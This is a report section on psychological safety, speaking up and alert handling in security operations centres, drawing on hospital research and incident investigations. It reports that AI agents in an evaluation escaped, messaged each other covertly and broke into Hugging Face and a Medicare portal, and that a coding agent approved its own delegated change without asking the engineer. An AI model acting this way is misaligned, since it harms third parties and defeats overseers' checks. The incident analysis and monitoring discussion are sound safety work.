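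Several results support Edmondson's explanation. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Drug injuries that involved no human error were unrelated to the survey ratings. If the well-led units had had sicker patients, they would probably have had more of these injuries too.

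With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also came up with her explanation after the data contradicted her hypothesis, as she recalls in Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*. She acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study is therefore good evidence that a low error count can mislead, but it can't show whether open teams make fewer mistakes.

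Other hospital research has the same weakness of relying on reported errors, which could fall because nurses made fewer mistakes or because they stopped mentioning them. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012) describes research in which nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes reported more of them, which the researchers say ultimately reduces errors. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways* (2011), a summary on a US government patient safety website, describes a study that linked nurses' survey answers to reported medication errors, and warns about the limits of such data.

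A SOC could avoid this problem by planting harmless mistakes, which hospitals can't do. For example, a manager could put some wrongly closed test alerts in the shift handover records, then count how many of the analysts who open them speak up.

Units in Edmondson's study differed in how they treated mistakes, even within the same hospital. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers of punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse in one of these units who had made a mistake said she had felt like a naughty toddler. Managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and told staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson regards this openness as a feature of small work groups, not of whole organisations. A company-wide average could therefore hide a night shift where everyone is afraid to ask questions.

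### Measuring psychological safety

The hospital study did not use the term "psychological safety". Edmondson (1999) defined it for teams in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* and introduced a questionnaire to measure it. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Agreeing with the second statement lowers the score.

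Edmondson gave the questionnaire to teams at an office furniture manufacturer, and 427 members of 51 teams replied. She checked whether members of the same team gave similar answers, because a team's average means little if half its members feel safe and half are afraid. Differences between teams accounted for about 39% of the variation in individual psychological safety scores, compared with 4% of the variation in how involved people felt in their jobs. Psychological safety was therefore partly a property of the team, although teammates still disagreed a good deal.

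She also asked team members about their performance and their "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback, asking for help and discussing errors. For each team, two or three managers who received its work then rated it on both. The table shows how strongly psychological safety correlated with each rating.

| Outcome | Rated by team members | Rated by outside managers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
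| Performance | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The correlations are higher in the first column, where the same people rated both psychological safety and the outcome. Someone who likes her team may give it high marks for everything, which creates a correlation even if safety has no effect on behaviour. This shared-survey bias may not explain the whole difference, because the outside managers also saw less of what the teams did. The managers' ratings of learning and performance had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, so they too may have given a team they admired high marks for both.

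Edmondson's interviews show what the scores could mean in practice. Members of one product development team consulted over a hundred customers and tried out many designs. One member said that people in other teams wait until after a meeting to voice their frustrations privately in the hall. In another development team, some members did not want to question the assignment because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped".

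The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that safety caused the learning or the performance. Managers may forgive a successful team's mistakes, which would make the team feel safe. Edmondson thinks the influence probably runs both ways, since people who see a colleague admit an error without being punished have a reason to admit their own. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to change how some randomly chosen leaders respond to mistakes and see whether their teams' behaviour changes.

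Most studies in this field still rely on what people say about themselves. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* examined 217 studies found in an October 2021 literature search. All of them used self-report, and none observed behaviour.

### Effect sizes across 136 samples

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table shows the average correlations between psychological safety and several outcomes, adjusted upward to account for imprecise questionnaires.

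| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice (suggesting improvements) | 0.31 | too few studies |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 between feeling safe and speaking up means that about 60% of the half of employees who feel safer would speak up more than the typical employee, compared with 40% of the other half. For information sharing, with a correlation of 0.52, the figures would be about 67% and 33%. Safety is clearly related to both behaviors, but it doesn't reliably predict what an individual employee will do.

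The result for individual performance is much less certain. The correlation was 0.40 when someone judged the person's performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure. The second figure may be too low, because objective measures such as financial results depend on many things besides one person's work. The correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding a stronger correlation were more likely to be published. For groups, it made no significant difference whether performance was judged by someone or measured objectively.

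The evidence on speaking up is more robust. Frazier and colleagues counted speaking up as part of a wider category of helpful behaviour that goes beyond the job description. The correlation between psychological safety and this category did not depend significantly on whether the same person had rated both. It was somewhat lower in unpublished studies (0.26) than in published ones (0.35).

Leaders appear to matter, but shared-survey bias affects this result too. In studies of groups, the correlation between psychological safety and good relations with the leader was 0.44 when the same people rated both and 0.15 when different people did. Among individuals, safety correlated at 0.63 with role clarity, meaning that people know what others expect of them. Clear rules about when to wake a senior analyst might therefore make a junior analyst less afraid to do it, although people who feel safe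 may also be more likely to ask what others expect.

These findings do not transfer directly to a SOC. Frazier and colleagues define voice as offering suggestions that the job does not require, but escalating a suspicious alert is part of an analyst's job. The research probably applies more closely when an analyst questions a senior colleague's decision or admits to closing the wrong alert.

Hospital results may also be unusually strong. A meta-analysis by He (2019), *How is safety climate formed*, covers the related idea of safety climate, which is employees' view of how much their workplace values safety. The factors that shape this view tended to have larger effects in health care than in other industries.

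### The decision to speak

Someone who isn't sure about a problem has to weigh what she could achieve by speaking against what it could cost her. In simplified form, she speaks when

p × (a × B + M) > S + (1 − p) × F.

Here p is the chance that she is right, a is the chance that someone acts on her warning, and B is the value she places on the harm this would prevent. M is the blame she would face for staying silent about a real problem. S is the cost of speaking at all, for example because she has to contradict a superior, and F is the added cost if she turns out to be wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of being right at which she speaks:

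p > (S + F) ÷ (a × B + M + F).

The table applies this to five invented situations. The unit is the embarrassment of one ordinary false alarm.

| Situation | a × B | M | S | F | She speaks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues listen and rarely blame | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| She must contradict a superior | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 30% |
| Colleagues seldom act on warnings | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
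| Managers punish false alarms | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| Managers punish missed attacks | 9 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

These pressures change the analyst's criterion without changing her sensitivity (d').

In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes Milliken and Morrison's interviews with 40 employees in fields such as finance and advertising. The most common reasons for silence were fear of a negative label and fear of damaging relationships at work. The employees also withheld suggestions for improving a work process, even though suggesting an improvement seems much less risky than reporting a superior's mistake.

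Other people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. A nurse in *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* had reported an error once or twice and never learned what the administration did about it. Another participant often didn't report errors because the process was unclear and might not change anything. Telling people what happened to their last report might solve this problem, but making them less afraid would not.

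Edmondson's 1999 study gives mixed support to the idea that expected benefit matters. She measured whether members believed their team could do its job well. Once she controlled for psychological safety, this belief predicted outside managers' ratings of the team's learning behaviour, but not the members' own reports of it. Members can also believe their team is capable without expecting it to act on a particular warning.

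Lack of time, as well as fear, can keep people from reporting errors. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes interviews with 12 clinicians at an Australian regional hospital, who named workload, staff shortages and fear of repercussions as barriers to reporting. Only two had reported an error in the past year. In *Medical errors*, a survey at a hospital in Kuwait, 54.7% of respondents said they did not report errors, and 38.1% named complicated forms as an obstacle. An overworked analyst who isn't afraid to report a colleague's mistake may likewise stay silent because she has no time to write it up.

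### Unspoken rules and status

Some people stay silent without weighing up whether to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified these beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, surveyed other people to see whether they held them too, and developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The beliefs were widespread and helped explain silence even after accounting for other factors.

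*Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, lists the five theories. The table restates them and adds an invented example of how each could lead an analyst to stay silent.

| Unspoken rule | Possible effect in a SOC |
|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism of the work personally | She doesn't question a detection rule that her manager wrote |
| You need solid data or a solution before you speak | She waits for proof of an intrusion before mentioning a strange login |
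| Don't go over the boss's head | She won't call the incident team while her manager is unavailable |
| Don't embarrass the boss | She says nothing in a meeting when her manager misreads a log |
| Speaking up has bad consequences for you | She hides a wrongly closed alert until after her promotion review |

The demand for solid data could be especially harmful in security, because analysts often escalate an alert so that someone with more access can find the evidence. A friendly manager may not be enough to remove such a rule. People sometimes feel no intense fear, but "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place", according to research quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. A manager who wants to hear half-formed suspicions may have to ask for them explicitly.

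It is less clear how much these beliefs change what people do, because silence is hard to measure. Employees who hold the beliefs may see themselves as quiet without actually speaking up less, and supervisors can't easily count the warnings that employees withhold.

Low status makes it harder to speak up and may also make others less likely to act on what is said. In interviews with 20 people at a Saudi hospital for *Attitudes of Doctors and Nurses toward Patient Safety within Emergency Departments*, nurses said that doctors underestimated them and did not welcome their input. Doctors often gave noncommittal answers to questions about the safety climate, so the interviews give mainly the nurses' side. First-line analysts are also usually junior to the people they escalate to, and may meet the same reaction.

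*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, a review of hospital research, found that younger or less experienced nurses were less likely to report errors. Low status is one possible reason, but newcomers may also recognise fewer errors or not know how to report them, and each of these problems needs a different remedy. The review also found that fear of consequences was a more common barrier in East Asia and the Middle East than in the United States, so a company with SOCs in several countries should not assume that one set of results applies to all.

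Leaders can reduce the effect of status by inviting contributions and showing that they value them, which researchers call inclusive leadership. Frazier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between inclusive leadership and individuals' psychological safety across five samples. This moderate correlation does not show how often a junior employee will contradict a superior during an emergency, when there is little time and being wrong is more embarrassing.

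### When blame produces more escalation

Blame can make people escalate more instead of staying silent. If managers punish missed attacks much more than false alarms, an analyst protects herself by escalating almost everything. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described this defensive escalation in centres that serve outside customers.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 doubtful alerts. She gives 200 of them a 20% chance of being attacks and the other 800 a 2% chance, and her estimates are right on average. The table shows what she escalates under three of the thresholds calculated earlier.

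| What managers punish | Threshold | Alerts escalated | Attacks escalated | Attacks kept back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 40% | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Neither | 10% | 200 | 40 | 16 |
| Missed attacks | 1% | 1,000 | 56 | 0 |

Fear of missing an attack adds 16 real attacks and 784 harmless alerts to the senior team's queue. As with the lenient criterion in the invented SOC, this helps only if the senior team keeps reading alerts closely. If the team would have acted on 80% of the attacks among 200 escalations, it must act on more than 57% of the attacks among 1,000 escalations to stop more attacks than before.

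Defensive escalation also moves the responsibility to someone else. The junior analyst can say that she passed the alert on, even if she didn't tell her colleague which of the thousand worried her most. A centre could reduce this problem by asking analysts to rate how suspicious each alert looks, but only if it doesn't punish them when a low rating proves wrong.

The number of escalations is therefore as ambiguous as Edmondson's error counts. A centre with few escalations may have skilled analysts, a quiet network or frightened staff, and one with many may have an open team or analysts protecting themselves from blame. If psychological safety improves, escalations could rise because people stop hiding doubts, or fall because they no longer fear blame. Managers would need to examine a sample of closed and escalated alerts to find out which has happened.

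Hospital research mostly concerns blame for admitting an error, which gives people a reason to keep quiet. For example, AHRQ PSNet's *Do leadership style, unit climate, and safety climate contribute to safe medication* (2017) describes a survey in which nurses who saw a non-punitive response to errors were more willing to report them. A SOC analyst with an unresolved alert can also get into trouble for staying silent. Managers who apply the hospital findings to SOCs without allowing for this could underestimate how many alerts a fearful team will escalate.

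### Can a team feel too safe?

Asking questions and discussing mistakes take time. Edmondson suggested in 1999 that this could reduce efficiency in highly routine work, where there is little to improve. On a machine-paced assembly line, for example, workers can learn little by asking for feedback they already get from the task.

She did not find such harm in her own study. Psychological safety and learning behaviour went together in all four types of team she examined, but she did not test how useful the learning was for each type of task. Frazier and colleagues' positive average correlation with group performance doesn't rule out such harm either. The average could be positive even if safety harmed performance in a few routine jobs. A correlation also measures a straight-line trend, so it could be positive even if performance declined once safety was already very high.

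Any harm from psychological safety would also depend on how people use it. Edmondson distinguishes it from "a careless sense of permissiveness". A SOC team whose members can speak freely may still agree not to discuss every alert from a Defender upgrade. If the team relaxes its standards because nobody criticises bad work, the problem is low standards, which a questionnaire about psychological safety might not reveal.

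An analyst handles both routine and uncertain cases. Discussing the hundredth harmless backup probably helps her little, but a colleague's question about a new exclusion could prevent years of missed alerts. A manager who measured only alerts closed per hour would see the time spent discussing the exclusion but not the benefit.

### Disagreeing with an AI system

People may find it risky to reject an AI system's advice, even though the system can't take offence. The manager who bought the system might take a complaint about it as criticism. A reviewer may also expect more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly following it, since she can defend following it by pointing to its recommendation.

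Suppose that blame is all she cares about. She overrules the system when

p > F ÷ (F + M),

where p is the chance that the system is wrong, F is her blame for overruling it by mistake, and M is her blame for following it by mistake. If the two are equal, she overrules it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If F is four times M, she does so only when she is at least 80% sure it is wrong. She would accept a recommendation that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong.

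In a log, this would look like automation bias, but she has noticed the problem and doesn't believe the advice, so training her to be more sceptical would not help. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject a lot of good advice. Half of the respondents to ISC2's survey said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an action recommended by AI goes wrong. If M is four times F, she overrules the system whenever she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong.

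Researchers could test how blame affects AI-assisted decisions by giving reviewers the same mix of right and wrong advice and varying whether they are penalized more for accepting wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Reviewers would say privately what they believe before they decide. If they doubt the advice but still accept it, blame is influencing them. If they believe it, over-reliance is the more likely cause. Until someone runs such a test with real colleagues and real consequences, the effect of blame can only be inferred from research on how people treat one another.

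Fear could also hide mistakes that people make with AI. Suppose an analyst pastes a command into a chatbot that her company forbids, gets a wrong explanation of it and closes a real alert. To warn her colleagues, she would have to admit that she broke the rule. If she keeps quiet, the next analyst may ask the same question and get the same wrong answer, and the centre's records will show no errors caused by AI.

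## Incident investigations: warnings seen, dismissed or not passed on

After an organisation misses an attack, investigators can often find a warning that someone received in time. They can date it and trace where it stopped, but they rarely establish whether the person who dismissed it was tired, stressed or afraid. Public records give detailed timelines for the Target breach and for two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. In all three, people had information days or weeks before anyone acted on it, and the published accounts do not attribute the delay to fatigue, stress or fear.

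### Target's malware alerts

In late 2013, intruders stole the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers from the retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the chairman's staff, reconstructs the warnings the company received.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Intruders enter Target's network |
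| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Intruders install malware for moving stolen data, and a detection tool from the company FireEye raises urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Intruders update the malware, FireEye's tool raises more alerts, and stolen data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
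| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

The first FireEye alerts came two days before the attackers began extracting data, so a quick response could have prevented much of the theft. Target officials testified that they did not know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them, 12 days after those alerts.

According to the staff report, Target's security team did not react to the alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues, however, report that the SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm. If so, at least one analyst noticed the problem and raised it but the company still failed to respond, and training analysts to notice more would not have helped.

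The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave little information about what the program did. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that employees may have taken it for a false positive if the tool raised alarms often. This would be alert fatigue, but it is a guess. The report does not include how many alerts the team received or what share were false.

Target's team had also not allowed the FireEye tool to delete malware automatically. A tool that deletes files by itself can also delete legitimate software. Whether the team's decision was a mistake, as it now appears, depends on how often the tool was wrong, and the report has no figures on that either.

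According to press accounts that the report cites, Target's own security staff had expressed misgivings about its payment terminals before the attack, and Visa had published two warnings that year about this type of malware. It is unclear whether Target acted on its employees' concerns. These employees had spoken up, so fear of speaking does not explain why the weaknesses remained.

The staff worked from press reports and expert analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic examination. Experts disagreed about how advanced the card-stealing malware was. One called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a government official called it "incredibly sophisticated". The report's summary is suitably cautious, saying that Target "appears to have failed to respond" to the warnings, but a chart at the end lists them as warnings that Target "missed".

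### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI tests its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. In July 2026, agents in one of these evaluations got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, describes four occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble.

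| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | Traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared service had failed | Found a serious compromise and took the service offline that day |
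| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated, then stopped the evaluation |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

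The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders noticed it, investigated it and correctly identified the source. The mistake, if there was one, was letting the evaluation continue. OpenAI does not give the reasons for the on-call staff's advice, but they may have treated the alert as a benign trigger, since an evaluation of hacking ability will produce activity that looks like hacking, as authorised tests did at the supercomputing centre in Illinois.

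Some of what the responders learned also seems to have been lost. On 27 June they knew that agents were using a shared service as an improvised message board. When staff found the more serious compromise eight days later, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The report does not explain why the leaders lacked this information, and the published timeline is consistent with several explanations. Someone may have been afraid to bother them, closed the case as resolved, handed it over at the end of a shift, or assumed the leaders already knew.

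The responses allow a rare comparison within one company. In just over three weeks, staff let an evaluation continue after one alert, took a service offline after another and stopped the evaluation after a third. The service had already broken down by 5 July, and by 19 July OpenAI knew that someone had attacked Hugging Face, although it says it saw no connection when that day's alert arrived. People may respond more firmly once they can see damage, but the later alerts also led to stronger evidence of a compromise, which would itself justify a firmer response.

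Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI's own, milder wording is that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither description fits the 27 June alert very well, because staff saw it and responded, but decided that it did not require them to stop the evaluation.

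The public account of what OpenAI's employees noticed and decided comes mainly from the company itself, and outside researchers have not checked it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They studied the agents, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but it was an adviser retained for OpenAI's response.

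OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI knew what the monitor had to find and does not report how many false alarms it would have raised in the same weeks. An earlier alert might also have made no difference, since the evaluation continued after the alert on 27 June, which came much earlier still.

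The company's new rules deal with this problem more directly. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they should pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued. However, the rule may give researchers who want their experiment to continue a reason to press for a "false positive" verdict.

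### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

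| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the vulnerability is real |
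| 15 September | The team confirms it |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. For up to 54 of those days, the company did not know what its agent had done. It found out only through a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days before the company told the agency. Better detection could have shortened the first period but not the second, which depended on when OpenAI decided to tell the agency.

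At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI waited because it wanted to know more. Employees also wait when they believe they need solid data before they speak.

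But Kwon was defending a company under heavy criticism, and his remark does not make clear who decided to wait or whether anyone objected. The security team may also have been handling many other incidents from the same review, or the company may have been taking legal advice. His apology does not show that anyone at OpenAI was afraid to report the incident.

The email then sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia has a 24-hour SOC, but according to Information Age the cybersecurity team found the message in a "daily sweep" of that mailbox. A daily check should have found it within 24 hours, so either nobody checked on 10 September or someone checked and overlooked it.

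The email's wording may have made it seem less urgent. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. The email then disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, but someone sorting through tips from the public could still have missed that it reported a break-in as well as a weakness. The team began checking the vulnerability after the weekend and confirmed it the following day.

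The reported documents show when people acted, but not how many other messages were in the mailbox or how busy the team was. Either an overloaded team or a well-rested one following its normal procedure for public tips could have produced this timeline.

### Failures at other points

Some well-known failures happened even though people had noticed the problem and spoken up. In 2003, NASA engineers were concerned about damage to the space shuttle Columbia and asked for images of it. Managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. In the Horizon scandal, the UK Post Office trusted its accounting system's records over the people who ran its branches. Encouraging the engineers or the branch staff to speak up would not have been enough, because the people above them did not act on what they heard.

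In the 3CX compromise of 2023, attackers tampered with the company's phone software. Security tools raised alerts about it, but people at first treated them as false positives. The mistake was understandable, because alerts about software from a known supplier usually are false positives.

After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to automation complacency in the operator who was supposed to monitor the self-driving system, and to a weak safety culture at the company. This is the kind of failure Bainbridge expected when a person has to watch a machine that usually works. The case supports the laboratory research on complacency better than the Target breach does, because investigators examined the operator's attention rather than just inferring it from the outcome.

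### Smaller software incidents

Most incidents are never officially investigated, so engineers also learn from accounts they share with one another. In a conference talk, *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed retells several accounts of incidents that involved AI tools. He manages incidents at the financial company Chime, but he collected these stories from other engineers.

In one story, a team was dealing with a fault in a service written in the programming language Go. An older Java version handled the problem correctly, so the team asked an AI tool to translate that part of the code into Go. The new code was hard to review because the team knew very little Go and the service's original author had left. It also came without tests, because nobody had asked for any, and it caused a second incident.

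Reed estimates that using the AI tool made the episode two to three times as long, though he admits he can't prove it. He also believes the person coordinating the response would have found a Go programmer if the team had mentioned it was relying on AI. The team may have kept quiet out of embarrassment, but it is at least as likely that nobody thought it was worth mentioning.

In another story, an engineer told the coding agent Claude to check with her before it changed a phrase. Claude gave the work to a second agent and then approved the result itself, which caused an incident. A log might show that the change was reviewed. But the engineer was never asked, so she could not have missed anything through fatigue or habituation.

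These stories show that such failures happen, but not how often. Engineers are more likely to retell an incident in which AI made things worse than one in which it saved ten minutes. Formal collections of incident reports have a similar weakness if companies choose which incidents to write up and how much to disclose.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. An investigator who knows which alert mattered finds it hard to picture the queue as the analyst saw it.

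OpenAI's report ends with a list of key events, 17 of which took place between 20 April and the alert of 27 June. In its account of those weeks, OpenAI mentions only one occasion on which its staff noticed anything, around 26 May. Investigators probably found most of the other events afterwards, when they knew what to look for, but someone who reads the list in order may wonder how the company overlooked so many.

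People whose decisions are being questioned have a reason to emphasise hindsight. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators the company was re-examining its judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information". OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase. Both may be right, but an urgent malware alert was a reason for suspicion before anyone knew the outcome.

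Whether Target's team was careless to leave the alert unanswered also depends on how many similar alerts it received. Suppose the tool raised 600 "malware.binary" alerts in a month, or 20 a day, and each took ten minutes to check. The team could have checked them all in about three hours and 20 minutes a day, and ignoring them would have been careless. If the tool raised 60,000, checking them all would have taken 333 hours a day, and the team would have had to leave most of them unread.

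Investigators also rarely study warnings that people handled well, such as one that led an exhausted analyst to stop an attack. Without those cases for comparison, it is hard to learn from incidents whether fatigue matters, even when investigators know who was tired.

Suppose a centre faces 100 attacks over several years, 40 of them while the analyst on duty is tired. The table shows how many the analysts miss if fatigue has no effect, and how many if it doubles the share they miss.

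| Analyst | Attacks | Missed if fatigue has no effect | Missed if fatigue doubles misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Rested | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Share of misses by tired analysts | | 40% | 57% |

An investigator who looks only at missed attacks might find that tired analysts were responsible for 57% of them. In this centre, that would mean fatigue had doubled the miss rate, but the figure would be the same in a centre where analysts were tired for 57% of attacks and fatigue made no difference. The investigator therefore has to know how often analysts were tired when they caught attacks as well as when they missed them.

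A single incident gives even less information. If a tired analyst missed an attack, her tiredness may have contributed, or a rested colleague might have missed it too. Investigators could check whether she had recognised similar alerts earlier in the shift. They could also give her alert queue to rested analysts who do not know the outcome and count how many dismiss the alert.

OpenAI may be able to provide some of the missing comparisons. According to The Straits Times, the company is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 to find other breaches. If it also counted the alerts that led staff to stop an agent in time, researchers could compare those with the alerts that staff let pass. A list of breaches alone would have the same selection problem as the older cases.

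### Why "human error" is not enough

"Human error" is a judgement that someone should have decided differently. It does not explain why the decision seemed right to that person, or show whether someone else in the same position would have decided better.

An investigator could call the advice of 27 June an error by OpenAI's on-call staff. To prevent a similar decision, the company would also need to know whether those staff had heard about the agent's behaviour in May, whether they had the authority to stop an evaluation, and what the downsides of stopping it would have been. If they lacked the information or the authority, replacing them with more alert colleagues would change little.

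OpenAI plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may decide to pause an activity. This suggests that at least some of these things were unclear in June, although the report does not state this outright. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responded to the earlier signals, so a fuller explanation may follow.

In the Uber investigation, the safety board's finding that the operator was complacent was correct, but it would have been incomplete on its own. The obvious response would have been to replace her or tell her to pay attention. By also making a finding about safety culture, the board held the company responsible for how it managed the people who had to monitor its vehicles.

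An investigation can also blame "the system" too readily. If a manager understood a warning and chose to ignore it, doing so hides a decision that someone should answer for. Investigators have to establish what each person knew at the time before they can tell such a decision from an honest misjudgement.

Blame may also make it harder to establish whether anyone saw a warning. Hospital staff report fewer errors when they expect punishment, and an analyst who fears for her job has good reason not to mention that she saw an alert and dismissed it. The official account could then conclude that nobody noticed the warning, and the organisation might buy a better detection tool even though detection was not the problem.

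To find out whether fatigue, stress or fear played a part, investigators need to collect evidence about them directly. They could record how long each person had been on shift, how many alerts they had already handled, what else they were doing, and what they expected to happen if they raised a false alarm. People forget these details quickly, so investigators should ask about them in the first days of an investigation.

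Some companies now want AI tools to write their incident reviews from chat logs and other records. Reed objects that a summary covers only the records the tool can access, while an investigator has to find what is missing from them. He thinks an AI tool would not have found the cause of one incident, which happened because someone had come back from vacation. An analyst who was too tired to read an alert, or too nervous to mention it, may not have left any record of that either, so an investigator has to ask her.

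## Trials of remedies

A remedy can make a reviewer's job easier without improving her decisions. To show an improvement, researchers have to compare people who get the remedy with similar people who don't, and measure the decision it is meant to change. Several experiments have used this method to test whether a remedy makes people less likely to accept wrong machine advice. The evidence on whether remedies help analysts notice attacks or speak up about them is less direct.

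### Reordering the queue

Putting the alerts most likely to matter at the top of an analyst's queue can help her notice attacks. A simple method is to sort alerts by the severity level that each detection rule's author assigned. Risk-based alerting also considers what else has happened on the same machine. A crashing document reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but together on one machine in one day they could mean that malware is sending data out.

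Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this idea on eight datasets in which they knew which alerts came from attacks. Their software scored each alert on its severity, its rarity, the irregularity of its timing, the number of other alerts around the same time, and the number of different rules that had fired. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert would rank above a randomly chosen harmless one. It averaged 0.92 for a weighted combination of the scores and 0.72 for severity alone; guessing would give 0.5. They set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, so the weights were not fitted to the alerts being ranked.

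The number of different rules was the most useful score. Rarity alone did no better than guessing, perhaps because a single attack can set off the same rule thousands of times.

The table shows how many attack alerts an analyst would see if she had time for only the top tenth of the queue. It covers the two datasets with the smallest share of attacks.

| Dataset | All alerts | Attack alerts | In top tenth, combined score | In top tenth, severity alone |
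|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS (Suricata) | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 |
| DEDALE (Sigma) | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 |

To score an alert, the best version of the software also uses alerts that come after it, so with a one-hour window the analyst gets the ranking half an hour late. When Uetz and colleagues let it use only earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone. They call this drop manageable, but a centre that has to rank alerts as they arrive would gain little on average.

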